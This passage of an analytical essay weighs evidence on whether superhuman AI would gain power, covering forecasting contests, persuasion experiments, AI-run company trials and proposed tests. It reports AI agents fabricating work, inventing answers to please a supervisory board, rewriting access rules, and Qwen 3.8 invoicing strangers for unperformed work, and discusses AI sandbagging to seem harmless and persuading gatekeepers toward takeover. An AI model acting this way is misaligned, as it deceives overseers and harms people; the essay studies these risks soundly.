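Most of the project's questions run until 2030, but some forecasts from the 2022 tournament can already be checked. All 11 skeptics had taken part in that tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions on AI and other subjects whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall.

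On AI, both groups expected too little, and superforecasters missed by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that AI systems went on to achieve on three tests:

| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
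| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Each result favours the specialists' expectations by a ratio of between 2 and 3.5. Multiplying the three ratios gives about 17, but this exaggerates the evidence because the same general improvement in language models raised all three scores. The tournament's participants also forecast when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters predicted 2035 and experts predicted 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025.

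These misses should make people less confident in superforecasters' predictions of how quickly AI will improve. But the tests measure only AI's ability, so they can't show that superforecasters are wrong about what AI could achieve with it. A skeptic could have predicted every score correctly and still expected people to remain in charge until 2450.

### The 2025 joint statement

In July 2025 the research centre CSET hosted a two-day workshop with members of two teams that had very different expectations about AI. One team had written *AI 2027*, a scenario published that April in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The other team, Narayanan and Kapoor, regards AI as a normal technology. Participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The two teams then wrote down what they agreed on in *Common Ground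 between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

Both teams agree that AI will be at least as important as the internet. They think AI systems might match or beat expert humans on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, and they name ARC-AGI-3 as a possible example, so GPT-6 Astra's scores on that test in September 2026 should not have surprised either side much. They also agree that at the end of 2029 an AI might still fail at a simple job such as booking a flight to Paris. Both teams want independent audits, and neither would let current AI systems control critical infrastructure.

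Their agreement about the next few years is what the three curves would lead us to expect, since the curves barely differ near the human level. The disagreements appear further ahead:

| Subject | *AI 2027* team | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of "strong AGI" | Individual medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not any time soon |
| Reliability on simple everyday tasks | Plausibly within five years, probably within ten | Much later |
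| AI that fully automates AI research | Rapid gains in ability | Limited by outside bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data |
| Controlling highly capable AI without solving alignment | Likely to fail as AI becomes more superhuman | Other controls will help to manage it |

"Strong AGI" here means systems that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper, including learning, adapting and working together. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys such a system within a decade. They have also written that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one.

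Naming these conditions was a concession, but neither would be much use as an early test. The definition of strong AGI already includes reliability and the ability to handle new situations, which skeptics say AI will lack for a long time. Most of the argument would be over by the time everyone agreed that such a system existed. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that nobody can build one in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from slow contact with the real world. The dispute about what intelligence can achieve is therefore partly about what it takes to produce it.

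Recursive self-improvement might show up earlier, but the teams set no threshold for it. They expect AI research to speed up before strong AGI, "but not dramatically so". METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and people could disagree about whether that is dramatic.

The row on reliability is more promising, because it gives a rough date and concerns tasks that anyone can check. If AI systems still make absurd mistakes when booking flights in 2035, the *AI 2027* team will have been wrong about something they called probable. But they could respond by moving their dates without changing their view of what strong AGI would do once it arrived. They had already moved their dates once by the time they published their scenario, when their medians were 2028, 2031 and 2031.

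Kapoor and colleagues say they are still working together on metrics that could distinguish their two futures in advance. A reader asked in reply what specific observations in the next two or three years would most change each side's view. The statement by Kapoor and colleagues doesn't include a list of such observations.

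## Forecasting and persuasion as a test

In April 2025, three months before the workshop, Narayanan and Kapoor published a prediction that could help decide between the two views. They wrote in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at predicting elections and other geopolitical events, least of all when those people work in teams and have "simple automated tools" to help them. They predicted the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

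Narayanan and Kapoor chose forecasting and persuasion because both feature in many hopes and fears about AI. They accept that AI is far better than people at chess, where fast calculation helps, but they think few real-world tasks are like that. In forecasting and persuasion they expect a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes nobody can avoid because the outcome is partly random, and they think people are already close to that limit. If so, returns to intelligence in both skills are capped just above the human level. They also argue that people could control AI much more easily if it can't greatly outperform people who use AI themselves.

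Narayanan and Kapoor put no number on "meaningfully", and they admit they don't know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience. They also rule out some evidence in advance. In earlier tests of AI persuasion, people either risked nothing or gave a £20 bonus to charity. Since people often donate willingly, they say, such tests don't necessarily show whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

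### How much of a forecast is luck

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

Now suppose that an event really has a 70 percent chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 70 percent and averages 0.21 over many such events, while someone who says 60 percent averages 0.22. If the true chance is q, the average score is

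q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The q(1 − q) term is irreducible error, so skill affects only (p − q)², which is 0.01 for the person who says 60 percent. If the best human teams usually come within ten percentage points of the true chance, even a perfect AI could hardly improve on them.

Gaps this small are also hard to detect. Over 50 questions like this one, the person who says 60 percent would beat the perfect forecaster about 22 percent of the time. The average gap would reach twice its standard error only after about 340 questions.

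### AI against the best forecasters

In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that AI systems are probably now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its continually updated test of AI forecasting. A year earlier, Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says he now thinks the models are close.

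Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives reasons to doubt the benchmark's comparison of AI systems with superforecasters. Superforecasters answered the institute's questions only once, in 2024, and AI systems now answer different ones. The institute adjusts Brier scores for the difficulty of the questions, but each adjustment adds uncertainty. AI systems also get multiple attempts, and if twenty equally good systems enter a contest, the luckiest will look better than it is. These objections are sensible, though Good Judgment has a reason to defend superforecasters' predictions because it sells them.

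Tournaments on the forecasting website Metaculus avoid the problem of different questions. As Metaculus' *FutureEval* explains, developers enter bots in a contest that repeats every four months, and selected professionals, called Pros, answer some of the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of ten Pros with a team of the ten top bots. Metaculus uses its own scoring scale for this, on which zero is a tie and a negative number means that the Pros were more accurate:

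| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result is close to a tie, but its p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the bots could be about six points better or worse than the Pros. The result also depends heavily on the choice of bots, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. In the summer's individual rankings, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

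The bot team gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and the spring of 2026, but only one point between spring and summer. A cap at the human level would produce this pattern, but so could chance, and it will take several more seasons to tell which explanation is right.

Metaculus also runs a seasonal cup that anyone can enter. In the spring of 2026, people took the first two places and Preseen's AI came third. In July, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15 percent chance that a bot would win the summer cup, but one won on September 5. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours for about $2,000, and beat four start-ups that had raised a combined total of more than $15 million.

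A cup with about 50 questions involves a lot of luck, and its human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world. Preseen's AI came third in the spring but had dropped to 40th in the summer cup by July. The specialised bots are also well ahead of ordinary models. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a bot that Metaculus built on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked only 33rd among the 54 people who answered more than three-quarters of the spring questions.

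### Money made from forecasts

Companies that sell AI forecasts make stronger claims. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes meeting the founder of a start-up whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. The Hindustan Times gives the figure as $1.94 million, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Another company, FutureSearch, told Alexander that it was beating the stock market by 25 percent. Its gain on Kalshi is smaller, at 6 percent since June on an initial $100,000.

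Companies whose bots lost money have little reason to say so. Alexander also explains how a bot could make a lot of money without being more accurate than the best human forecasters. A person may need hours to find one badly priced bet and can put only a few thousand dollars into it before the price corrects, while a bot can bet on hundreds of markets every week.

In that case, an AI with the accuracy of an ordinary expert made a fortune because it was fast. This gives proponents some support, since an AI may not need to think better than people to outperform them. But the AI also needed a complementary input, badly priced bets, and these became scarce. The founder told Alexander that he couldn't repeat the feat because his AI had already taken the easy money and rival bots were competing for what was left.

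### Chatbots against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four persuasion experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. Most of the researchers work at Oxford University or the UK AI Security Institute, which funded the study. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the effect of a chat about a non-political topic.

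The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard, including prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they shifted agreement | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
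| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over coached debaters comes from a comparison within a single experiment. Before coaching, the debaters trailed the AI by 6.0 points, measured the same way. No individual persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap a little, but the debaters' improvement was so small that it could have been due to chance. They seem to have lacked speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters.

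The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. The shift in opinion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each additional claim added less. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about four points, so another four points would take about 114 claims, which is a lot to read in a typical 14-minute conversation.

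In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from a British fundraising company competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The company had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The persuaders were strangers typing to paid volunteers, with little at stake. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may respond differently to someone they know, and experienced salespeople or politicians might do better than the persuaders they tested. They also blocked pasting, which kept AI-written messages out of the human conversations but may have slowed people who normally use prepared answers.

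### Has the prediction failed?

Narayanan and Kapoor don't seem to have said publicly how they read the 2026 results. Their critics disagree about whether their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have failed. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls them "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". Alexander, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about most things, says he has thought about this prediction longer than any of their others without finding a decisive refutation. In July he judged that the best people and the best bots were too close to tell apart, with bots perhaps slightly better in finance and people slightly better elsewhere.

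The prediction has held so far on forecasting. The team contest on Metaculus matches the prediction's wording most closely, and the bots haven't beaten the Pros there. The cup is a poorer match because people entered as individuals and some questions were about things like the price of oil. But the lead humans had in 2025 has gone, so a clear win for the bot team over several seasons would now refute the prediction.

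Narayanan and Kapoor could avoid that result by broadening what counts as "simple automated tools". Human forecasters already use AI for research. If the tools could include an AI superforecaster, a human team could copy its answers and never do much worse than the AI, so the prediction could hardly fail.

Alexander says he would change his mind if AI reached the level of the best human forecasters and then stopped improving. He would then think that there may be something special about the human level, and that Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research. If AI instead improves far beyond that level, he thinks we should worry that it will do the same in other skills. He expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI models could pass the Pros by mid-2027.

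A plateau could still mean either that AI had stopped improving or that it had reached the irreducible error, which no mind could get below. In the second case, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about forecasting, but that would be weak evidence about skills in which luck plays a smaller part.

Their prediction about persuasion is mostly untested. They had dismissed tests in which people gave £20 to charity, so they can consistently dismiss one in which people gave up to £1. They made this objection more than a year before Hackenburg and colleagues published, so they did not invent it in response to that paper. A quiz experiment came closer to what they had in mind. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than paid human persuaders at steering people towards wrong answers, which reduced what the quiz takers earned. But the sums were small, and the human persuaders were not trained experts.

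No one has tested AI against a team of persuaders equipped with simple tools, either. The AI's advantage over the debaters came from how much it could write, so giving the debaters a file of prepared paragraphs might have removed much of that advantage.

Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for the prediction has held up less well. They thought people were already close to the limit in persuasion, but the AI shifted opinions over 40 percent more than the coached debaters did, so people were not near the limit in text conversations about policy. They also wrote that people's lack of speed is irrelevant in most areas, but speed seems to have decided these contests. They can still hold that people resist much more strongly when following the advice would hurt them, but they would need evidence for that.

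### One month and five years

Even a clear AI lead in the Metaculus cup would only show skill at predicting events up to about four months away. Companies and governments often need to look years ahead, and good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test them rigorously over such periods. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting start-up Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgment still gives an advantage over those longer periods. This is only his opinion, though it is more credible because he has a commercial interest in saying the opposite.

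An AI's lead over people in one-month forecasts could persist or vanish over longer horizons. Suppose that today's information explains everything about the present and a shrinking share of what happens later, and that an AI uses all of this information while people use 80 percent of it. If the share halves every six months, the AI explains 18 percentage points more than people do at one month, but only 0.02 points more at five years. If the share halves every five years, the AI's lead is 20 points at one month and still 10 points at five years. The first case would support Barak and Edelman's argument about long horizons and the second would undermine it, but month-long contests could hardly distinguish them.

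There is some evidence that more skilled human forecasters can predict further ahead. The Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study in which Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. This gives proponents some support for forecasts within a year, but it doesn't cover five-year forecasts or forecasters better than any person.

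There is direct evidence on how AI's advantage in persuasion changes over time. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants, and 2,782 rated the policies again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

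Skeptics can point to the shrinking lead, and proponents can reply that the AI kept a larger share of its effect than people did. In each experiment, participants had only one short conversation per topic. People who talk to an AI every day might be influenced much more, or might get used to its arguments, and the researchers say this still needs testing.

### From better advice to power

Persuasion bears more directly on power than forecasting does, because an AI could use it to get money or access that nobody planned to give it. The effects measured so far would not give an AI much power. If one voter in ten had a conversation like those in the study, average agreement across the electorate would move by about 1.3 points at first and by 0.2 points some months later. An AI could hold all those conversations at once, but it would have to reach the voters and keep their attention for a quarter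 of an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues note that how many people see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is.

An AI seeking access to a bank account or a data centre would need to convince only a few people, and could keep trying. The average shift in opinion among thousands of volunteers is therefore a poor guide to whether it would succeed. The people who control access have been warned and have more to lose than the volunteers, but the AI could look for the most persuadable of them.

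In the near term, persuasive AI is likely to give power to whoever controls it. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that rich campaigns could gain from better access to it, and that AI companies could gain by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, warns that letting only governments use persuasive AI could help authoritarian regimes stay in power. A skeptic about AI takeover could accept all of these claims, since they concern people using AI to gain or keep power.

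A forecast brings power only when someone acts on it. A human superforecast can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while an AI forecast from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes about ten minutes. But Alexander doubts that politicians and voters will use AI forecasts much, because people already have AI systems on their phones and still repeat false claims without checking them.

In an example of his own, Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. His own movement has been putting its money and energy into such a treaty. They gave probabilities of 1 percent and 2.2 percent. Alexander decided that AI forecasters probably aren't good at such unusual questions, and admitted that he was rejecting their advice the first time it seriously challenged his worldview.

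## What evidence both sides could accept

Critics on each side have explained what they find wrong with the other side's evidence. Turned around, their complaints describe a test that would be hard to dismiss:

| Complaint | What a test needs |
|---|---|
| Games have fixed rules, exact scores and free resets | An open setting, where rivals and customers adapt and nobody can start again |
| Intelligence may just be another word for success | A measure of ability that testers take separately, before the contest |
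| The winner may simply have had more knowledge, money or permission | Equal money, data and tools, with the human side using AI |
| People cover too narrow a range of ability | Several levels of ability, some above the best people |
| Today's AI systems can't persist, and chaos may cancel out skill over long periods | A horizon of months or more |
| The loser can reinterpret the result | Thresholds for both outcomes, which both sides fix beforehand |

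Ability is harder to measure than it looks. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 11 models in charge of a simulated company's finances for 132 months. Only 16 percent of the runs lasted to the end, and a model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) did significantly better than its counterpart with 397 billion. This probably shows that the number of parameters is a poor measure of intelligence, though a skeptic might take it as a sign that extra intelligence is worth little.

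Exam designers have a better method. They give many people the same problems and estimate each person's ability, θ, together with each problem's difficulty, b. In one version, the odds of solving a problem are

10^(θ − b)

so each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by ten. An AI system's place on this scale doesn't depend on whether it later makes any money. The scale also continues above the best people, as long as the test includes problems that they fail and whose answers someone can check. Leadership and persuasion are hard to measure in this way, so the scale would mostly cover the ability to process information, which is what Barak and Edelman expect to be AI's main advantage.

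Giving AI-run companies equal permission is also awkward. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes HurumoAI, a company that the journalist Evan Ratliff staffed mostly with AI agents. LinkedIn soon banned all but one of the agents' profiles, and later banned that one too. Organisers could get around such barriers by giving each AI-run company a human proxy who signs contracts and opens accounts on instruction and makes no decisions. But proxies would remove the limits on access that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise, so a full test would need some AI-run companies with proxies and some without.

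### Why agreement in advance is not enough

Even if both sides accept all these conditions and the AI wins, skeptics could still decide that the market was unrepresentative, as the skeptic in the earlier Bayesian example did without making a mistake. To avoid this, researchers would have to find out beforehand, without using any AI results, whether success in the market correlates with influence outside it. If their findings had raised that skeptic's probability that the domain was representative from 10 to 60 percent, the same win would have had a likelihood ratio of 1.9 instead of 1.1.

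Researchers could first try the test on people by asking managers to run a simulated company and checking whether those who do well have also built larger firms or reached higher office. If the true correlation is 0.3, about 85 managers would be enough to detect it four times out of five. To study real companies instead, researchers could use national registers like Sweden's, which might show whether people whose small firms grew quickly went on to run large firms or towns.

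Barak and Edelman doubt that leadership talent carries over between settings as well as talent for chess or mathematics does. They mention Steve Jobs, who did far better at Apple than at NeXT. If success doesn't carry over reliably even between two computer companies, success in a simulation could be a poor guide to political power.

A strong correlation among people might also fail to hold for AI systems, which could win a simulation by exploiting flaws that human managers would never notice. Researchers should therefore have the same models run real companies too, and compare the rankings. Even then, a company's growth is better evidence about whether an AI could gain money and allies than about whether it could win an open conflict, because customers buy things willingly, whereas people would resist a takeover.

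### Firms run by AI and firms run by people

Barak and Edelman themselves imagine a contest between a firm run entirely by AI and a firm whose human chief executive has AI engineers and advisers. The advisers have to justify each decision with reasons people can check, for example that selling a product at a loss will gain market share. The AI chief executive can follow a strategy that has no short explanation and succeeds only if everyone sticks to it. Barak and Edelman doubt that this kind of "three-dimensional chess" would work.

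The obvious measure is each firm's value after a year or more. Proponents should expect the AI firm to pull ahead, and its lead to grow as more capable models run it. Barak and Edelman should expect the human-led firm to keep up, no matter how capable the models become.

If the same model advises the managers of a human-run firm and runs the other firm, the managers can do whatever it recommends. The firms would then tie, and each side could claim that the result supports its view. Organisers could prevent this by giving the human-run firm only short-term AI, models that do one task at a time, produce something people can judge, and remember nothing between tasks. If the human-run firm lost, skeptics could still blame its managers, so the skeptics should choose them.

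Several simulations from 2026 come close to parts of this test. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had 16 models run a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. The models set prices, bought advertising, negotiated with business customers, and had to infer from incomplete records what customers wanted. Even in their best runs, only three models finished with more than $1 million. Claude Fable 5 did best, with $12.6 million, but a simple fixed rule earned $15.8 million.

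This seems to support Barak and Edelman, who expect rules of thumb to do as well as clever plans over long periods, though the rule benefited from resets without penalty, because Chen and colleagues tried many versions in the simulator and kept the best one. The long horizon is probably not the only reason the models did badly, since no model they tested finished a 50-day version with more than its starting cash. However, 50 days may be too short for a new company to earn back its costs. Much higher results do seem possible in the simulator. Chen and colleagues loosely estimate the maximum at $2.2 billion, about 140 times what the rule earned.

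Other simulations make the competition more realistic. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six AI-run farms, roasters and shops trade with one another for 90 simulated days, so each faces rivals that adapt. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, closely followed by GPT-6 Astra. *CEO Arena* (2026) compares eight models by replacing one company at a time with a rule-based manager while its rivals stay the same. A human team with AI tools could take a company's place in the same way.

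The main difficulty with all such simulations, as *Business Arena* (2026) describes it, is that real markets have hidden, changing conditions and no single correct course of action. Simplified markets are easier to score, but they leave out much of what makes business hard.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven models each received a computer, $300 and instructions to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had any revenue. One model, Qwen 3.8, had invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. Three days is hardly long enough to judge a business, and Bottleneck Labs doesn't report a human team attempting the same task.

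Luna's shop in San Francisco has a three-year lease, which is long enough for a test, but there is only one such shop, and people help run it. Luna told Sherwood News that a board of advisers at Andon Labs helps with certain things. Entrepreneur quotes an employee as saying, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation." Anyone who used the shop as a test would have to record this help.

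Auditors would also have to check the results, because AI agents often report work that never happened. Ratliff estimates that 10 percent of what his agents tell him is invented. Accountancy Vanmorgen's *AI een bedrijf laten runnen?* (2026) describes a T-shirt and mug company that the Amsterdam professor Sander Klous set up for AI agents to run. The agents made up answers to please the supervisory board and rewrote the rules about who could consult whom.

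| Trial | Setting | Length | AI systems | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench | Simulated company | 500 simulated days | 16 models | A fixed rule |
| CEO Arena | Simulated markets | 500 simulated days | 8 models | A rule-based manager |
| Bottleneck Labs' trial | Real money and internet access | 72 hours | 7 models | One another |
| Luna's shop | Real shop | Three-year lease | One agent | Nothing |

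None of these trials compares AI with people who have the same budget and their own AI tools, which is the comparison skeptics care about most.

### Trading and forecasting with equal capital

Organisers could instead give an AI and a human team with AI tools the same capital, have them bet on events a week, a month, a year and five years away, and compare their profits at each horizon. Barak and Edelman should expect the AI's lead to shrink almost to nothing at the longest horizons. Proponents should expect some of the lead to remain, and more capable systems to keep more of it.

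If the AI won, a skeptic could say it did so by being fast, as the bot on Kalshi seems to have done. Limiting both sides to the same number of bets each month would remove that excuse. A proponent could explain a loss by saying that rivals had already corrected the prices, leaving nothing to win. Organisers could address this by also scoring forecasts on questions that nobody trades.

Luck is a bigger problem. Suppose the AI earns an average of 5 percentage points a year more than the people, and the yearly gap has a standard deviation of 15 points. The average gap would take 36 years to reach twice its standard error, because (2 × 15/5)² = 36. Thirty-six pairs of traders could produce the same amount of data in a year if their results were independent, but traders in the same markets tend to win and lose together.

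Five-year forecasts also take five years to check. Han and colleagues suggest a way to shorten the wait. Their simulation uses 132 months of real economic data but hides the dates and the company's name so that models can't recognise events such as the COVID-19 pandemic. People and AI systems could forecast several years ahead with data disguised like this and check their answers the same day. The disguise would have to be good, because a model that recognised the period would be recalling what happened instead of predicting it.

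The closest existing trials, the contests on Metaculus, cover only the short end of this range.

### Research on a fixed budget

In the remaining candidate test, two laboratories receive the same equipment and money for experiments. AI directs one, and scientists with AI tools direct the other. After two years, judges who don't know which laboratory produced which finding count the important results that other groups have repeated. Proponents expect the AI to choose much better experiments, while skeptics expect the number of experiments they can run to limit both laboratories about equally.

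The choice of field could decide the result in advance. Suppose the budget pays for 100 experiments and each can produce at most one discovery. Even a perfect AI could only double the output of scientists who succeed half the time, but it could make 100 times as many discoveries as scientists who succeed once in 100 attempts. Proponents would prefer fields where scientists rarely succeed, and skeptics would prefer fields where they often do, so the two sides should choose several fields with different success rates.

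Proponents whose prediction failed could object that a clever AI would not have accepted the fixed budget. Organisers could test this difference between short-run and long-run returns by letting each laboratory's next budget depend on its results. Skeptics whose prediction failed could object that making discoveries is not the same as having power, which is fair unless earlier research has shown that people or firms that make more discoveries also gain more influence.

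METR's November study of research at Anthropic can't replace this test because it compared the company with its own past, not with a human-staffed laboratory on the same budget.

### One test in full

The following design is only an illustration. Nobody has agreed to it, and the two sides would have to negotiate its numbers.

The organisers set up 100 groups of five small retail companies. The companies in a group open in the same week, in the same trade and in similar towns, but don't share customers. People with short-term AI tools run one company in each group, and AI systems run the other four. On the ability scale, one of these systems is one unit below the best human test-takers, one is level with them, and the other two are one and two units above them.

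Each company receives $100,000, as Luna's shop did, and up to $200,000 more for its decision-makers' salaries or computing. The total is $150 million. Skeptics choose the human managers from people who have run profitable businesses. Each AI-run company has a person to sign documents on its behalf, and the organisers record any other human help.

After a year, auditors estimate what each company would sell for, leaving out anything it gained by fraud. This rule is necessary in a real market, but it may understate what a hostile AI could gain. A company that survives beats one that fails, and if both fail, the one that lasted longer wins. The organisers then count, for each AI level, how many of the 100 groups the AI-run company won against the human-run one:

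| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The AI level with the best people wins fewer than 10 groups more than the AI one unit below | Void |
| The AI two units above the best people wins at least 65 groups, and at least 15 more than the AI level with them | Returns keep rising |
| The AI two units above the best people wins at most 5 groups more than the AI level with them | Returns flatten |
| Anything else | Undecided |

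The test includes the least able AI to check that the setting rewards ability at all. Ability helps people in ordinary careers, so a market where it made no difference would be unrepresentative, and every curve would look flat there. The test should also be void if the AI that matches the best people wins more than 80 groups, because more able systems would then have little room to score higher.

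An AI could beat people under these rules even if the skeptics are right about returns to intelligence. If it won 70 groups when its ability matched the best human's, and still won 70 when its ability was two units higher, its advantage would come from something other than extra ability, such as working through the night.

Suppose the groups don't influence one another and the four AI levels have chances of 30, 50, 65 and 78 percent of winning each group. The test would then correctly show rising returns more than nine times in ten. If both levels above the best people instead had only a 50 percent chance, the test would correctly show that returns flatten about three times in four, and most of the remaining results would be undecided or void. In either case, the test would declare the wrong side the winner well under 1 percent of the time.

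A much smaller test would be nearly useless because luck alone could easily produce either a rise or no rise. With 20 groups, the difference between two equally good AI levels would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points. CEO-Bench ran each model only three times, and GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run but went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. Reporting each model's best run, as Chen and colleagues do for their main comparison, makes an erratic model look better than it is.

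### "Not intelligent enough yet"

If the most able AI did no better than the others, proponents could reply that returns will appear at a higher level of ability. No finite test can refute this. But if they say beforehand where they expect an effect, a null result should still reduce their confidence.

A proponent might be 80 percent confident that returns are high and think that, if so, the effect is equally likely to appear first at one, two, three, four or five units above the best people. Null results at one and two units would rule out two of these five possibilities, for a likelihood ratio of 0.6. The proponent's confidence should then fall to 71 percent. Null results up to four units would reduce it to 44 percent.

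Proponents who expect no effect until AI is ten units above the best people could ignore all these results, but they would then be making no claim about how much power the next few generations of AI will gain. The same applies to skeptics who respond to an AI victory by saying that returns will flatten a little further up.

### Evidence that comes too late

An AI that took power would convince every skeptic, but by then nobody could use the evidence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares making a similar point about controlling AI. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Ideas for controlling AI have to work after the gap, even though people can test them only before it.

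Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp gap. They place Microsoft midway between powerlessness and world domination, since nobody can simply switch it off but it can't easily take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through this middle region too, where people can observe problems and correct them.

If they are right, some useful evidence could arrive in time. An AI system might, for example, acquire money or computers without permission and keep them for months while people tried to take them back. This would be stronger evidence than the break-in at Hugging Face, and it is close to the subject of the best shared crux in the 2023 project.

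An AI that expects to lose has a reason not to try. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI systems to captive dragons that do nothing until they are all fully grown. Barnett and colleagues object that we can't learn how dragons would behave, because none exist. Testers measuring returns to intelligence can partly avoid the problem of an AI holding back by telling it to gain as much as it can in a contained contest. This gives the AI a reason to compete openly, though it could still lose on purpose if it wanted to seem harmless.

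### Who has to prove what

Barnett and colleagues put the burden of proof on proponents. They don't demand to see an unfriendly superintelligence, but they call a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems "functionally unfalsifiable". They compare fear of AI's hidden motives to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone, which is logically possible but implausible without specific evidence. Their essay is mainly about what AI systems will want, but the demand for predictions applies equally to what intelligence can achieve. They published it on the website of Mechanize, and they write that Mechanize's critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in who bears the burden of proof.

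A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay argues that skeptics have to explain why every possible long-term strategy would fail to give an AI a large advantage, since the AI needs to find only one that works. Nobody could check every strategy individually, but skeptics can argue from a general mechanism such as chaos. They would then need to show that this mechanism limits skill in contests for power.

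Some proponents reply that the charge of unfalsifiability applies to both sides. If both expect the same things until AI is far above the human level, neither can test its view against the other's before then. But the skeptics' claim that AI will never gain power over people is easier to test in principle, because a single takeover would refute it. That takeover would also be the catastrophe proponents warn about. No number of years without a takeover would refute the proponents' claim that some AI will eventually gain power over people.

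People also have to decide what to do before the evidence is in. Let p be the probability of a takeover, L the loss it would cause, r the fraction of the risk that a precaution removes, and C the precaution's cost. The precaution is worth taking if

p > C/(rL)

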